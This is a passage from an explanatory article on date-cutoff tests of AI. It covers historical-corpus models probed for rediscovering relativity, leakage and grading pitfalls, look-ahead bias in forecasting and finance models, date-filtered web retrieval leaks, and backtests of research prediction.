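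A cutoff only limits what the corpus may contain. Einstein wrote the 1907 and 1911 papers in German, and the English edition of the relativity anthology, which includes the 1911 paper, appeared in 1923. A corpus of English books and newspapers up to 1911 would probably include neither paper, only secondhand accounts. Levine and colleagues' corpus is also mostly English, although they plan to add other languages. A tester should therefore list which of the key papers were in the model's training data, because the test could be very different for two models with the same cutoff.

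The gap between 1911 and 1915 also makes the theory harder to keep out, because a program can't distinguish texts written only four years apart by their language. A single copy of the anthology filed under the wrong date would give the model the whole theory. A feature in *Nature* by Philip Ball covers several of these projects, and 张佳欣 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises it for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. According to that summary, talkie could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s, two decades past its cutoff.

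A test about one theory is easier to check for leaks than a test of general knowledge, because the builder knows what to look for. Physicists could read every passage in the corpus that mentions both gravitation and relativity, which may be a manageable amount of text. They would still miss subtler clues, such as how much books written after 1915 emphasize Mercury's orbit.

### Machina Mirabilis and its prompts

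Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the best-known attempt at such a test. His GPT-1900, also called Machina Mirabilis, was meant to find out whether a model trained only on pre-1900 text could arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to 张佳欣, Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment, which later became famous as a route to general relativity.

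For the photoelectric effect, one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which sounds a little like Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in separate quanta. Most of the other answers failed. The model's sentences were plausible and in the language of the period, but they showed little understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

The elevator thought experiment illustrates the equivalence principle. Suppose a beam of light crosses an elevator accelerating upwards. The floor rises while the light is on its way, so to a passenger the beam appears to curve downwards. If acceleration and gravity have the same effects, gravity must bend light too. A model that reaches this conclusion has made a short deduction from a premise the tester supplied. Einstein drew the same conclusion in 1907, eight years before he completed general relativity.

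A prompt can also move the cutoff. Heinrich Hertz noticed the photoelectric effect in 1887, but Philipp Lenard didn't publish the most puzzling fact about it until 1902, which is that brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones. Telling a model this is reasonable, since Einstein knew it too, but doing so in a test with a 1900 cutoff moves the cutoff to 1902, at least for this subject.

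A tester could find out how much a prompt gives away by writing several versions. The first could ask which facts are hardest for current physics to explain, the second could name Mercury's orbit, and the third could describe the elevator. If the model succeeds only with the third, most of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. The tester could also use decoys, such as Newcomb's discrepancy in the orbit of Venus, which turned out to be an error in the data. A model that responds to it with an equally bold new theory of gravity is probably not judging the evidence.

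Hla gave some versions of his model more help than a prompt can provide. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained the base model further on physics texts and sample answers, then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the exercises, the model was given evidence for the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay, and had to work out why its nineteenth-century physics could not explain these phenomena.

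Training on such scores can give a model the answer, just as training on a modern judge's choices can. If the model at first explains the photoelectric effect by light quanta once in 1,000 tries, making this its usual answer takes about log₂ 1,000, or ten, bits of information. A pass-or-fail score can supply up to one bit each time. This version went through 385 training steps, which could easily convey ten bits if the scorer gives higher marks to explanations that resemble modern physics. A right answer about the photoelectric effect would then be a trained response, and only success on a subject outside the exercises would count as a discovery.

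The card gives this version a physics score of 0.58 but no rule for awarding points, so the number doesn't show how close any answer came to quantum theory. Hla chose step 385 because the score peaked there. Picking the best of many versions by test score means that the winning score overestimates how well the model would do on new questions. The training also started from the base model, whose corpus includes some text from after 1900.

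A sister model, *GPT-1905*, has the same number of parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. According to its model card, it learned about Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. Giving both models the same prompts would test whether the later model's five extra years of physics bring its answers closer to Einstein's. However, the later model's corpus is also almost twice as large, which could account for some of the difference.

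### Reading the answer into the text

A grader could easily give the model too much credit for the phrase "independent pulses". In 1897 the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a rapid succession of separate pulses in the ether. The model could have picked up the phrase from the debate about X-rays, where it had nothing to do with quanta.

Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect is much more specific. Light delivers its energy in indivisible units, the energy of a unit is proportional to the light's frequency, and an electron absorbs one whole unit at a time. The fastest electrons therefore leave the metal with an energy of

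E = hν − W

where h is Planck's constant, ν is the frequency of the light, and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. Below a certain frequency, E would be negative, so no electrons come out however bright the light is. A theory of pulses without the rule about frequency doesn't predict this. Graders could decide before the test that an answer must include the prediction, and "independent pulses" would then fail.

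Numerical predictions also help in testing for general relativity, but only some of them are evidence that a model has found it. A model with a 1911 cutoff should get no credit for predicting that the Sun bends starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, because that figure is in Einstein's 1911 paper. Johann Georg von Soldner had published almost the same figure a century earlier, using Newton's theory and treating light as a stream of particles. General relativity predicts 1.7 seconds. The unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, was already known by 1911, so the model's theory should produce this number without a constant adjusted to fit.

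Special relativity is more difficult to grade, because part of the theory was in print before Einstein. Its formula for time in a moving system is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the speed of the moving system, c is the speed of light, and x and t are the place and time of an event as measured at rest. Lorentz had an equivalent formula in 1904, but treated t′ as an aid to calculation. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, notes that predecessors such as Henri Poincaré regarded it as fictitious, while Einstein took it to be the time a moving clock shows. A model with a cutoff at the end of 1904 could copy the formula from its corpus, so to demonstrate rediscovery it would have to state Einstein's interpretation and draw a consequence from it, such as that two clocks will disagree after one of them has been on a journey.

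The grader may also choose the right hypothesis for the model. According to the article on 虎嗅网, current AI can produce many candidate hypotheses but cannot tell which one deserves years of work. If that is true, a test that accepts a list of hypotheses can hide the weakness. When a model lists 50 explanations and passes because one of them is right, the grader has contributed log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information by picking it out. The model should have to commit to one theory before anyone grades it.

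Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a lenient grader would accept 2 percent of the answers from a model with no insight, the chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. A single striking answer therefore means little unless the tester reports the number of attempts.

Blind grading would reveal some of this generosity. Graders could receive the model's answers mixed with passages by real physicists of the period, without knowing which are which. A second group could score the same answers against a false theory, such as one in which the energy of a light quantum depends on brightness instead of frequency. If the false theory gets about as many matches as the true one, the graders are finding what they were told to look for.

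### Why a pass and a failure differ in weight

Bayes' rule shows how much a leak weakens the evidence from a pass. The strength of the evidence from any result depends on how much more often a capable model would produce that result than an incapable one. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that a capable model passes half the time, with or without a leak.

| Result | Capable model | Incapable model, clean corpus | Incapable model, leaked theory |
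|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50% | 1% | 20% |
| Failure | 50% | 99% | 80% |

If the corpus is clean, a capable model is 50 times as likely to pass as an incapable one. If the theory has leaked into the corpus, it is only 2.5 times as likely. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the model is capable. A pass raises the probability to 71 percent if the corpus is clean, but only to 11 percent if the theory has leaked.

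In practice the researcher won't know whether the theory has leaked into the corpus. If there is a 10 percent chance that it has, an incapable model passes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 percent of the time. Even this modest doubt weakens the evidence from a pass by two thirds, to about 17 to 1.

A leak changes the evidence from a failure much less. With a clean corpus, an incapable model fails 99 percent of the time and a capable one 50 percent, so a failure favours the view that the model is incapable by about 2 to 1. If a leak lowers the incapable model's failure rate to 80 percent and leaves the capable model's unchanged, the ratio drops to 1.6 to 1. But a capable model would probably benefit from the leak as well. If it then passed 80 percent of the time, the ratio would rise to 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, because the leak would have made the test easier for a capable model to pass.

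Testing several discoveries helps less when one leak could reveal more than one of them. Five independent passes at 2.5 to 1 would multiply to about 98 to 1, but a model could learn about light quanta and both theories of relativity from one misdated textbook. Discoveries from unrelated fields would be better, especially obscure ones that few later books describe. The tester would then have to check the older literature more carefully, since an obscure idea may have been in print before its official discovery.

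A failure is also evidence only about the model that failed. GPT-1900 is small and learned from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a leading model, so its many failed answers are very weak evidence about what the far larger models of late 2026 could do. There is too little historical text available to train a model of that size. Levine and colleagues estimate that the historical text within their reach would support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, and a corpus that stopped in 1911 instead of 1930 would be smaller. Unlearning general relativity in a modern model would avoid this shortage, but for now nobody could be sure that the theory was gone.

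So the test that Hassabis describes can't yet be run on the models people most want to test. If a small historical model fails, the result doesn't show whether the cause is a lack of scientific imagination or a problem with the training data, such as too little text, bad scans or a missing German paper.

### Whether a language model could make the leap

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is more basic. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. He thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that general relativity required.

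Zahavy's argument rests on how little data Einstein had. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and Zahavy counts Mercury's orbit as its only known anomaly. Experiments had also shown, to about one part in a billion, that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, but Newton's theory already allowed for that. Einstein therefore had almost no data from which to induce a new theory, and he could not have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy believes Einstein found them by simulating physical situations in his mind, such as what a falling person feels, and suggests that AI will need models of the physical world to do the same.

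Anyone who thinks a text-only model is very unlikely to be capable of finding general relativity should be very suspicious of a pass. If the odds that the model is capable start at 1 to 1,000, and a pass is 50 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, a pass raises those odds only to 1 to 20. A leak or a hint would still be the more likely explanation, so it would make sense to search the corpus for the passage that revealed the theory.

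Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions. The equivalence principle, arguably the biggest of Einstein's leaps, had been in print for several years by 1911, so a success from a 1911 corpus would leave much of Zahavy's claim untested. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test it better, because the corpus could include special relativity but not the equivalence principle.

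Some evidence already counts against the strong form of his claim. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. 张佳欣 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards this as a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute force. But he says that it still combined ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein. That contrast may be too sharp, since Einstein also combined existing ideas when he applied Riemann's geometry to gravity. A better reason for caution is that Einstein had to recognize that there was a question to answer, which Erdős had already done for the AI.

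### Artificial worlds with invented laws

Another way to keep the answer out of the training data is to invent the laws. For *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) built pairs of simulated worlds, in which one world follows a familiar law and its twin follows an altered one. For example, the force of gravity falls with the square of distance in the familiar world and with distance to the power of 2.3 in its twin. An AI agent based on Claude Code receives a table of observations with neutral variable names, can analyse them with Python, and has to report the law.

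This removes the need for an old corpus, so testers can use the strongest available models. Grading is also more exact. Chauhan runs the reported law to see whether it predicts observations the agent has not seen, and separately checks whether it matches the law that generated them. When 22 of the 60 planned trials had been graded, the two checks had already given different results.

| Altered law | Correct predictions | Correct law |
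|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Air resistance | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In one air-resistance trial, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. The agent then reported the familiar law with an exponent of 1 because it was simpler, and its predictions were still accurate enough to pass. In the gravity trials, the agent usually found the right kind of law, but small errors probably built up over several orbits and spoiled the predictions. A rediscovery test that accepted either a correct prediction or a correct law would have counted both partial successes as passes.

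Mullainathan and colleagues found a similar split in a model that they trained on orbits in many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Because the model was specialised, the result is weak evidence about general-purpose agents that can write and run their own analyses.

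Chauhan calls the benchmark "contamination-resistant, not contamination-proof". A model has read about inverse-square laws many times, which may help it find a similar law or make it settle on the familiar one instead. Comparing results from each altered world with those from its familiar twin would show which happens, but only two of the graded trials came from familiar worlds.

The greater loss is that the agent can succeed by adjusting a known law. In one of the gravity trials, it noticed that the orbit itself was slowly turning, rejected the inverse-square law and found an exponent of about 2.30. The astronomer Asaph Hall reasoned the same way about Mercury in 1894. He proposed that gravity falls with distance to the power of 2.00000016, which accounts for the missing 43 seconds of arc. Hall would have been right in an artificial world built on a changed exponent, but the real explanation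 required a new idea of what gravity is, which could not be reached by adjusting the exponent.

The agent also starts with a table of relevant observations, so someone has already decided what needs explaining. A designer could instead build a world that depends on an unfamiliar concept and hide the clues among thousands of ordinary facts. But the designer would have to think of the concept first, and the obvious candidates, such as clocks that run at different rates or space that curves, already appear in a modern model's training data through accounts of Einstein's work.

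## Forecasting, finance and research-prediction tests with recent cutoffs

Most date-based tests use a cutoff much later than 1911. Economists and developers of forecasting systems usually set it a few months or years in the past, so that they can use a modern model or train one on plenty of dated text. The outcomes are therefore also recent, and modern training data often covers them in detail.

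### Look-ahead bias

Sarkar and Vafa give look-ahead bias a precise definition. They split an outcome into the best prediction anyone could have made from the information available at the time and a remainder, ε, that nobody could have predicted:

outcome = best available prediction + ε

A forecast that uses only the available information cannot be correlated with ε. Look-ahead bias is present when

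Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0

where Cov is the covariance, which is zero for uncorrelated quantities. The difficulty is that nobody knows the best available prediction, so ε is unknown too. Sarkar and Vafa therefore looked for events that are almost entirely ε, and chose very close elections.

Researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 the biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They told it to use only information from before election day and asked who was more likely to win. Even in races with margins of 0.5 to 2 percent, the model picked the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time, when it should have been right about half the time. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. If its editors had updated them after the elections, some of the later information may have come from the prompt instead of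 the training data.

A second test used 1,000 calls between companies and their investors from September to November 2019. The model was instructed to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information up to the date of the call. It mentioned COVID-19, a name that did not yet exist, in 6.8 percent of cases, compared with 12.2 percent without the instruction to ignore later information.

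Other traces were less obvious. Pandemics, disease outbreaks or supply chains came up in 26.6 percent of the predictions for 2020, compared with 19.7 percent of the predictions for 2019 made from calls in 2018. A single warning about supply chains would not look like a leak, and some of the increase may be legitimate, since tariffs were already disrupting trade in 2019.

Tests like these can prove that a model uses later information, but they don't measure how much that information improves a forecast. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tried to measure both what a model remembers and the effect of that memory. They studied the US economy and the documents of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee.

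To measure memory, they named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of economic growth had been above or below 2 percent. They scored the answers with AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | AUC on 100 quarters |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, in the version that ends before each quarter's year | 0.48 |
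| ChronoGPT, 2011 version | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 0.64 |
| Seven modern models | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The 2011 version scored 0.60 even on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which its training data cannot have covered. It may have associated some dates with better times than others. Another test asked whether the committee had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. A model with no access to the outcome scored 0.79, and the researchers drew no conclusions from that test. A score above 0.5 is therefore poor evidence of memory unless it exceeds the scores of models with no access to the answer.

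Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than the version of ChronoGPT trained only on data from before the outcomes, so they seem to have memorized which periods had strong growth. None clearly beat the 2024 version after correction for the seven comparisons. That version is small, but its training data also runs past nearly all the outcomes.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by having each model read the committee's documents and using its readings in a statistical estimate of growth in the current quarter. The models with later knowledge ranged from 0.9 percent less accurate to 3.4 percent more accurate than the restricted ChronoGPT. But the test had only 150 forecasts covering 50 quarters, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 9 to 13 percent.

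The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting an improvement of 3.4 percent would take nearly seven times as many quarters, or more than 80 years of data. The statistical estimate was also no better than the average of past growth, which made it poorly suited to detecting an improvement. The result is compatible with either no look-ahead bias or a moderate amount.

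### What point-in-time models cost

A point-in-time model avoids the problem because its training data excludes the outcomes. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. The team trained the first version of each on only 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, repeating the text about ten times for ChronoGPT and roughly seventy times for ChronoBERT, which classifies text instead of writing it. They made each later version by training the previous year's model on another year of text, adding 65 billion tokens in total by 2024.

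The shortage of text lowered performance. The first ChronoGPT scored 37 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for an everyday scene. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model of about the same size with no date restriction, scored 48 percent, and training ChronoGPT more on the same text did not close the gap. The gap was smaller for ChronoBERT, which scored about 85 on a set of language tasks where the unrestricted ModernBERT scored 88. ChronoBERT also slightly outperformed the original BERT of 2018.

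These losses may not matter for a particular use. He and colleagues used the models to predict next-day stock returns from news headlines between 2008 and 2023. The resulting portfolios had about the same risk-adjusted returns as portfolios based on Llama 3.1, which is five times the size of ChronoGPT and whose training data covered most of the period. The team concludes that look-ahead bias is modest in this task. This is plausible, because the language models only convert headlines into numbers, and a separate regression fitted to earlier returns makes the prediction.

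DatedGPT, a series of twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, gave a different result. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, its developers found that models whose training covered the outcome period had an advantage of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation in predicting returns. The two findings are compatible because look-ahead bias depends on the model and the task, but neither is a safe guide to a new application.

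Model versions with yearly cutoffs also lack information that a forecaster would have had. Arunkumar and colleagues used the version that ends in December 2020 for every document from 2021. For a statement from December 2021, that model lacked almost a year of legitimate news. If an unrestricted model does better, part of its advantage may come from knowing that news.

ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT also involve some hindsight. To train them, He and colleagues kept only text that a recent program rated highly for educational value, so present-day standards determined which writing from the 1990s the models learned from. This probably reveals little about share prices, because the program rates quality and not whether a prediction came true.

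### Web pages that keep their old date

A model that has never read about an outcome can still find it online. Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, and in a backtest their developers usually rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. But a page's owner can update it while the search engine keeps the original date.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They took 393 questions from Metaculus whose outcomes became known between 2021 and 2025, and set the cutoff for each at the day the question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages for each from Google. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then compared each page with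 the known outcome and rated the leak:

- 0: no later information, or none that is relevant
- 1: later information on the topic that doesn't help to answer the question
- 2: a weak hint
- 3: strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question
- 4: the answer itself

About a third of the pages contained later information. Since each question had so many pages, few questions escaped.

| Worst page found for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
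|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Rated 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Rated 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also rated 134 of the pages. The model's ratings matched theirs on 76 percent, counting 0 and 1 as the same rating, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. So the exact percentages are uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

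The researchers identified four ways the information got in. The simplest was an update to the page. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, which its owners had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

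Some pages carried a false date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that checks the date printed on each page would have accepted it. The fourth way that later information leaked in was through omission. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war. No single sentence in the timeline leaks the answer, but the whole timeline is strong evidence for it.

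Leaks were more common for older cutoffs. On Google, 46 percent of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27 percent when it was in 2025, presumably because the older pages had had more time to change. Rerunning the backtest in a few years with the same questions and filter would probably produce more leaks.

El Lahib and colleagues tested the effect on forecasts using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. They asked gpt-oss-120b, whose training data ends before 2025, to forecast each question with different sets of pages.

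| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Rated 0, no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Rated 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Rated 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Rated 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

With clean pages, the model scored barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent. Fewer than five leaked pages cut the score (lower is better) by more than half.

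An ordinary backtest would probably show a smaller effect, because the researchers chose questions with a known leak and gave the model the leaked pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them. As a rough estimate, if a page with the answer lowers the score to 0.129 for 41 percent of questions and the rest stay at 0.242, the average would be about 0.20. Even that improvement of nearly 0.05 could easily change the ranking of competing systems.

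The ranking in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) depends on much smaller differences. Murphy tested a forecasting system on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts before the outcomes are known. Converted to Brier scores, the system's lead over Cassi, one of the strongest rivals, was about 0.006 on prediction-market questions and 0.024 on questions about statistical series. Murphy's system made its forecasts in a backtest, while the rivals had submitted theirs in advance, so any leak from the web would have helped only Murphy's system.

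Murphy took more care than most to prevent this. The system combined a search engine's date filter with a language model that read each result and discarded any with later information. Its data tools returned nothing dated after the cutoff, and it could not open the pages that would announce the outcomes. A second language model then checked 2,272 search results from half of the questions and labeled 341 of them as leaks. The first model had caught 320 of those, but it had also discarded 577 (30 percent) of the results that the second labeled clean.

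By this count, only 1.5 percent of the results that reached the forecaster were leaks. But a forecaster uses many results for each question, and 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search (18 percent) had at least one leak. Murphy points out that this doesn't show how much the leaked results changed the forecasts. The two models also made mistakes in both directions. The first discarded a page about typical weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, and the second flagged a page on Ethiopia only because a link on it had a later date in its title.

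Date limits on the data tools cannot keep out all later information, because statistical offices revise their figures. A series that stops at the cutoff may still contain numbers nobody had at the time. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by using an archive that keeps each series as it stood on a given date.

Web pages need the same treatment, and El Lahib and colleagues recommend saved copies with a recorded date, though they did not test this. According to them, a group called FutureSearch already restricts its forecasters to saved pages but ranks those pages with today's Google. The order of the results can still reflect what later turned out to be important.

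### Predicting later research

Some developers use a cutoff to test whether a system can predict future research. They give the system the literature up to a certain date, have it propose questions or hypotheses, and look for those in later papers. Unlike an election, a research idea has no clear date, because it may circulate in talks, drafts and reviews for a year before the paper appears.

For ShadowMiner, Choi set the cutoff at January 1, 2026, ten days after the release of the language model that wrote the hypotheses. The model's training data could not have included any paper first made public after that date. The system produced 103 hypotheses on nine topics in AI, and OpenAI's o3 judged that 40 of them, or 39 percent, matched a later paper. But some papers were dated by their journal or conference volume, which can appear months after the text first went online. Only 27 hypotheses,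 or 26 percent, matched a paper on the preprint site arXiv, where the recorded date is the day the paper became public.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, since Choi did not check whether the other 13 also matched something on arXiv. One of those matches was certainly wrong, because the paper was in the database twice and the second copy had the date a program last collected it.

Even a correct date does not establish foresight, because a preprint from January 2026 usually describes work done in 2025, when the model could still have learned the idea. Hypotheses that a panel of language models classified as already covered by existing papers matched later work in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 24 of 71 for those classified as new. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the system mostly extends research already under way.

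Choi also moved the cutoff back to June 2024, and the share of matches rose to 51 percent. With the earlier cutoff, the model could have memorised some of the matching papers, and there were 27 months of later papers to match instead of about nine. Choi therefore rightly draws no conclusion from the rise.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) proposes stricter rules and applies them to research on the atmospheres of planets around other stars. A system may use only papers published by the end of 2020 to propose research questions. Nobody may change the questions once the search of later papers begins, and a fixed procedure decides whether papers from 2021 to 2026 answered them. Of the ten questions in the first trial, later papers answered two, made some progress on seven, and independently raised the tenth without resolving it.

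An influential analysis had found surprisingly little water vapour on the planet HD 209458 b, and one of the answered questions was whether this finding was real or an error of method. By 2025, three later analyses had found a normal amount. The question looks like foresight, but the system's original draft had taken the low figure for granted. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), which also documents the system, records that an editor merged two of the questions and rewrote three before the set became final.

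Mao concedes that people who edited the questions knew the later literature, but argues that this change made the question testable without giving away the answer. The change doesn't give away the answer, but a large part of the achievement is doubting this figure rather than another, and an editor in 2026 could have known which figure to doubt. A rule against later changes to the question would not catch knowledge that had already gone into it.

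Later knowledge also affected one of the simple methods that Mao used for comparison. For this method, Mao took the most-cited papers from before the cutoff and asked whether their conclusions would hold. It caught four conclusions out of 125 that later work overturned, while picking papers at random caught none. But the citation counts were from 2026, and a paper gains citations when other researchers dispute it, so the counts helped identify the conclusions that were later overturned.

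Mao's most useful check was to repeat the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. The language model GPT-4.1, which wrote the questions, had training data up to June 2024, so that data could have included later papers only for the first three cutoffs. When GPT-4.1 wrote questions without further help, later papers answered 14.7 percent of them for those three cutoffs and 16 percent for the last. If the questions had drawn on later papers in the training data, the share should have been lower for the last cutoff.

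This is good evidence against a large effect of memory on this measure. But there were only 50 questions for each cutoff, so a difference of about ten percentage points in either direction is still possible. The model's questions were also very broad, and memory would help little with a question that almost any later paper touches on. Later papers overturned the assumption behind one of these questions in two cases, both with a 2010 cutoff.

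IdeaScientist has a different safeguard. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, gave their system an offline library instead of the web and hid everything in it from after January 1, 2026. The system receives a problem taken from a later paper and has to propose a solution. This keeps out updated pages, but three other routes remain open:

- The team trained the system on 14,500 papers from after the cutoff and rewarded it for agreeing with them. The 277 test papers come from the same pool, so the system may have learned which approaches were becoming popular in 2026.
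- The problem statement comes from the test paper. Its authors had already decided which question was worth asking.
- The team followed the references of papers from 2026 and added any missing works to the library. Later researchers thus helped to choose which older papers it contains.

The untrained version of the system avoids only the first of these. IdeaScientist scored 14 percent higher than the strongest open-source rival, but the score is an average of novelty and quality ratings from the same language model that the system is built on. This average doesn't directly measure whether the system predicted what researchers later did.

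| Safeguard | Used by | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff after the model's release | Choi | earlier drafts of later papers, ideas in circulation, wrong dates |
| No changes to the questions after the search begins | Mao | knowledge used in writing or editing them |
| Scores before and after the end of training | Mao | small effects, and differences between the periods |
| Offline library with later papers hidden | Liu and colleagues | knowledge in the model, the problem statement, the choice of older papers |

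A tester could also ask the model to complete the titles of the later papers, but this test would miss an idea that reached the model through a blog post or a review.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Asking about things that have not happened yet is more reliable. ForecastBench and a similar benchmark, FutureX, collect forecasts on open questions and score them once the outcomes are known. When a forecast is made, no training data or web page can contain the outcome, even if it is misdated, and editors can't know it either. A model may still have read a draft of a coming paper, but this is legitimate information because any human forecaster could have read it on the same day. A success may therefore owe more to being well informed than to insight.

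The main drawback of asking about future results is the wait. Some of ForecastBench's questions about statistical series resolve after 7, 30 or 90 days, soon enough to compare current systems. Scientific questions take much longer. In August 2026 Mao published 200 questions about exoplanets, along with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change. Papers from 2027 to 2030 will determine the results, and nobody may collect them before 2031. By then, the language model behind the questions will be long out of date.

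The gap between August and January is meant to exclude papers that were already on their way to publication. Four and a half months may be too short, since much of the research that appears in 2027 was probably under way when Mao published the questions.

Long waits also make it hard to gather a large sample. Mao calculates that it takes about 209 questions per method to distinguish a method that exposes a false assumption 10 percent of the time from one that does so 3.2 percent of the time. The 200 open questions come from four methods, with only 50 from each. If one method exposed five false assumptions and another none, the difference would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). A backtest can supply more questions at once, but adding questions doesn't stop later information from leaking in.

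Comparing systems on the same questions helps because some questions are much harder than others. Murphy found that differences in difficulty accounted for 62 percent of the variation in scores. Even so, 400 questions were not always enough to tell two systems apart. The forecasting system Grok 4.20 had taken part in only one of the two rounds, and the gap between its score and that of Murphy's system was well within the range of chance.

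Open questions also don't solve the problem of grading. When two people independently judged whether later papers had answered 90 of the questions in Mao's backtests, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two leading language models agreed with each other much more, at 0.60, but neither agreed well with the people. Unless somebody finds clearer criteria before 2031, the open questions will be just as hard to grade.

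### What a date-based benchmark should report

1. **What each date means.** It should be the day the text first became public. Choi's matches fell from 40 to 27 when only such dates counted.
2. **The training cutoff of every model involved**, including models that judge or filter, and the dates of any text used for further training. IdeaScientist learned from 14,500 papers later than its own cutoff.
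3. **When somebody collected the web pages, and how many questions had a leak.** The share of pages is not enough. In Murphy's audit, leaks made up 1.5 percent of the results but affected 18 percent of the questions that used a web search.
4. **What happened to the questions and sources after the cutoff.** This includes edits, revised statistics and current citation counts. An editor rewrote the question that became Mao's best example.
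5. **The score of a model or method that cannot know the answers.** Guessing can do better than chance, as the 2011 version of ChronoGPT did with an AUC of 0.60 on later quarters.
6. **The smallest effect the test could detect.** Arunkumar and colleagues found no significant advantage from later knowledge, but their test would have missed one of 5 percent.
7. **How well independent graders agree**, with people among them. When GPT-5 reviewed the 40 matches that o3 had found for ShadowMiner, it accepted only 18.
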